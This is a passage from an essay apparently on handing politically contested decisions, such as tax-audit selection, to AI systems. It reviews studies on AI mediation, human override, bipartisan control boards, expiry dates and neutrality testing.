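Later work supports the idea that AI can help groups agree. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the odds of complete agreement were more than four times as high with an AI facilitator. If 30% of groups agreed completely without help, for example, roughly 65% would do so with it. Persuading people to take part may be harder. In an experiment with 1,850 Germans, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion with AI than one run by humans, especially if they saw AI as risky.

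In the tax-audit case, even a perfect mediator might get Democrats and Republicans to agree on how to choose returns, but the next governor could ignore the agreement. Mediation still requires each side to trust the other to keep the bargain, whereas delegating the choice to a neutral machine does not.

### Does mediation create its own dependence?

Critics object that people could depend on an AI mediator too. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine overvalues agreement and gives humans a secondary role, in which they write and rate opinions alone while the machine looks for a compromise. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, favor AI-assisted discussion but warn that people who let AI form their opinions may become worse at reasoning. They recommend requiring people's approval for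 anything the AI writes, having it offer several options instead of one, and making its help optional.

How serious this is depends on whether people could manage without the mediator. Tessler and Bakker's experiment suggests they could, since participants preferred the amateur's statement 44% of the time, and groups converged similarly when they did. A council that switched off its AI mediator could hire a human and lose little except time, whereas a tax office that had stopped training auditors would be much worse off without its AI.

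The danger is greater if people stop taking part. The Habermas Machine already predicts how each member will vote, so an organizer in a hurry could skip the real vote. *Habermolt* (2026) moves from mediation to delegation by proposing AI representatives that deliberate for people, on the grounds that reading and writing take up too much human attention. *Agora* (2026) instead uses AI to teach people how to find consensus themselves, which answers the objection better if the skill carries over to real disputes.

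### Keeping delegated authority correctable

If governments delegate decisions to algorithms, people want to be able to challenge the result. In a conjoint experiment, Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, asked 1,213 Americans to judge five proposals each for using an algorithm in a government program. The proposals varied in nine ways. People found an algorithm more acceptable when the government gave them notice, explained its decisions, offered a hearing and kept a human involved. Similarly, *Humans versus machines* found that people accepted a human and an algorithm deciding together as readily as a human deciding alone, but were less willing to accept an algorithm by itself.

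People may care less about safeguards that make an algorithm less effective. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* reports two studies in which more than 3,000 Germans were willing to give up transparency and a public role in designing police and health care algorithms for small gains in effectiveness. Both findings could be right if people value a hearing in their own case more than openness in general. But outsiders need openness to notice when a system is getting worse, and a government might be able to drop that openness without much protest.

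Safeguards can also encourage delegation without making it much safer. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people to choose between predictions from an algorithm and from an equally accurate human. They chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, and the option to adjust its predictions raised that share by seven percentage points. Yet people were less likely to adjust the worst predictions, and decisions became less accurate overall. A right to overrule the audit AI could similarly reassure voters while correcting few of its mistakes.

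In a polarized country, it also matters who can overrule the AI. If a Republican governor's appointee hears the appeals, a Democratic voter who turned to the AI to avoid that official would still have their appeal decided by them.

### Cross-party control

One solution is to stop either party from changing the system alone. A board with equal numbers from both parties could approve the audit AI's instructions and updates and appoint the people who hear appeals. This would address the fear that a governor might quietly rewrite the instructions.

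The evidence comes from older institutions, and it is mixed. Mexico's computer-drawn districts, to which the parties can propose changes, are an encouraging example. But the US Federal Election Commission often deadlocks on contested cases, because it needs four votes to act and no party may hold more than three of its six seats. If the audit board deadlocked, the old version of the AI would keep running as tax law changed. The Supreme Court's June ruling would also probably let the president fire the members of a federal board.

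A survey experiment could test whether joint control reassures voters. It would offer every respondent the same AI, controlled by the governor for half of them and by a bipartisan board for the other half.

### Expiry dates

In the tax-audit model, when both parties must consent to any change, a machine stays until both want to remove it. An expiry date would let either party end the delegation by refusing to renew it. The table uses d = 2 and assumes that one party expects to win 62.5% of elections.

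| Machine's error variance (s²) | Better for the two sides together | Without an expiry date | With an expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Machine | Stays | Parties renew it |
| 2 to 4 | Machine | Stays | Ends |
| 4 to 6 | Party rule | Stays | Ends |
| Above 6 | Party rule | Parties remove it | Ends |

An expiry date ends the use of some machines that are still worth having. For anyone worried about losing control, that is a smaller mistake than setting no expiry date and keeping some that aren't, because the parties can adopt a better machine later.

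Deciding how long the machine should run is harder. In the tax-audit model, a party in office may gain only from a transfer of at least five terms, or 20 years if terms last four years. By then the tax office might have no auditors left, and the parties would have to renew the machine whatever they thought of it. An expiry date is therefore useful only if a human office is ready to take over. For example, the office could have people choose a tenth of the audits every year, which would keep them in practice and provide a standard for judging the machine.

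This argument comes from a model, and the history of expiry dates in other laws only partly supports it. The federal ban on assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. But in 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring Patriot Act surveillance powers permanent, after the Justice Department argued that it needed them. A tax office that relied on its AI would probably make the same argument for keeping it.

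### Neutrality audits

Instructing an AI that selects tax returns for audit to be neutral is not enough, so testers would need to check its choices. Such checks are easier to run on software than on a human official. Testers could submit two large batches of invented returns that were alike except for signs of the taxpayer's party, such as donations. If the AI picked 2% of the "Republican" returns and 2.4% of the "Democratic" ones, testers would need about 21,000 returns in each batch for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for a human auditor to read, but an AI system could process them quickly.

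*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls for continuous checks on whether AI mediators treat people fairly. This is an argument for audits, but it isn't evidence that audits would persuade partisans.

Passing the test might not settle the dispute, because the parties could disagree about what neutrality means. An AI that ignored party could still affect the parties differently, just as Florida maps drawn without political data favored Republicans. If it focused on small businesses, for example, it might audit more Republicans. Republicans could then demand equal audit rates, while Democrats could insist on equal treatment of similar returns.

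Partisans may also reject results they dislike. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which people thought a chatbot was biased only when it disagreed with them, though both versions were equally slanted. Even after Georgia recounted its 2020 presidential ballots by hand and confirmed that Joe Biden had won the state, most Republicans nationally continued to tell pollsters that his election was not legitimate. Disputes over whom to audit may be harder to settle because, unlike a recount, they have no right answer.
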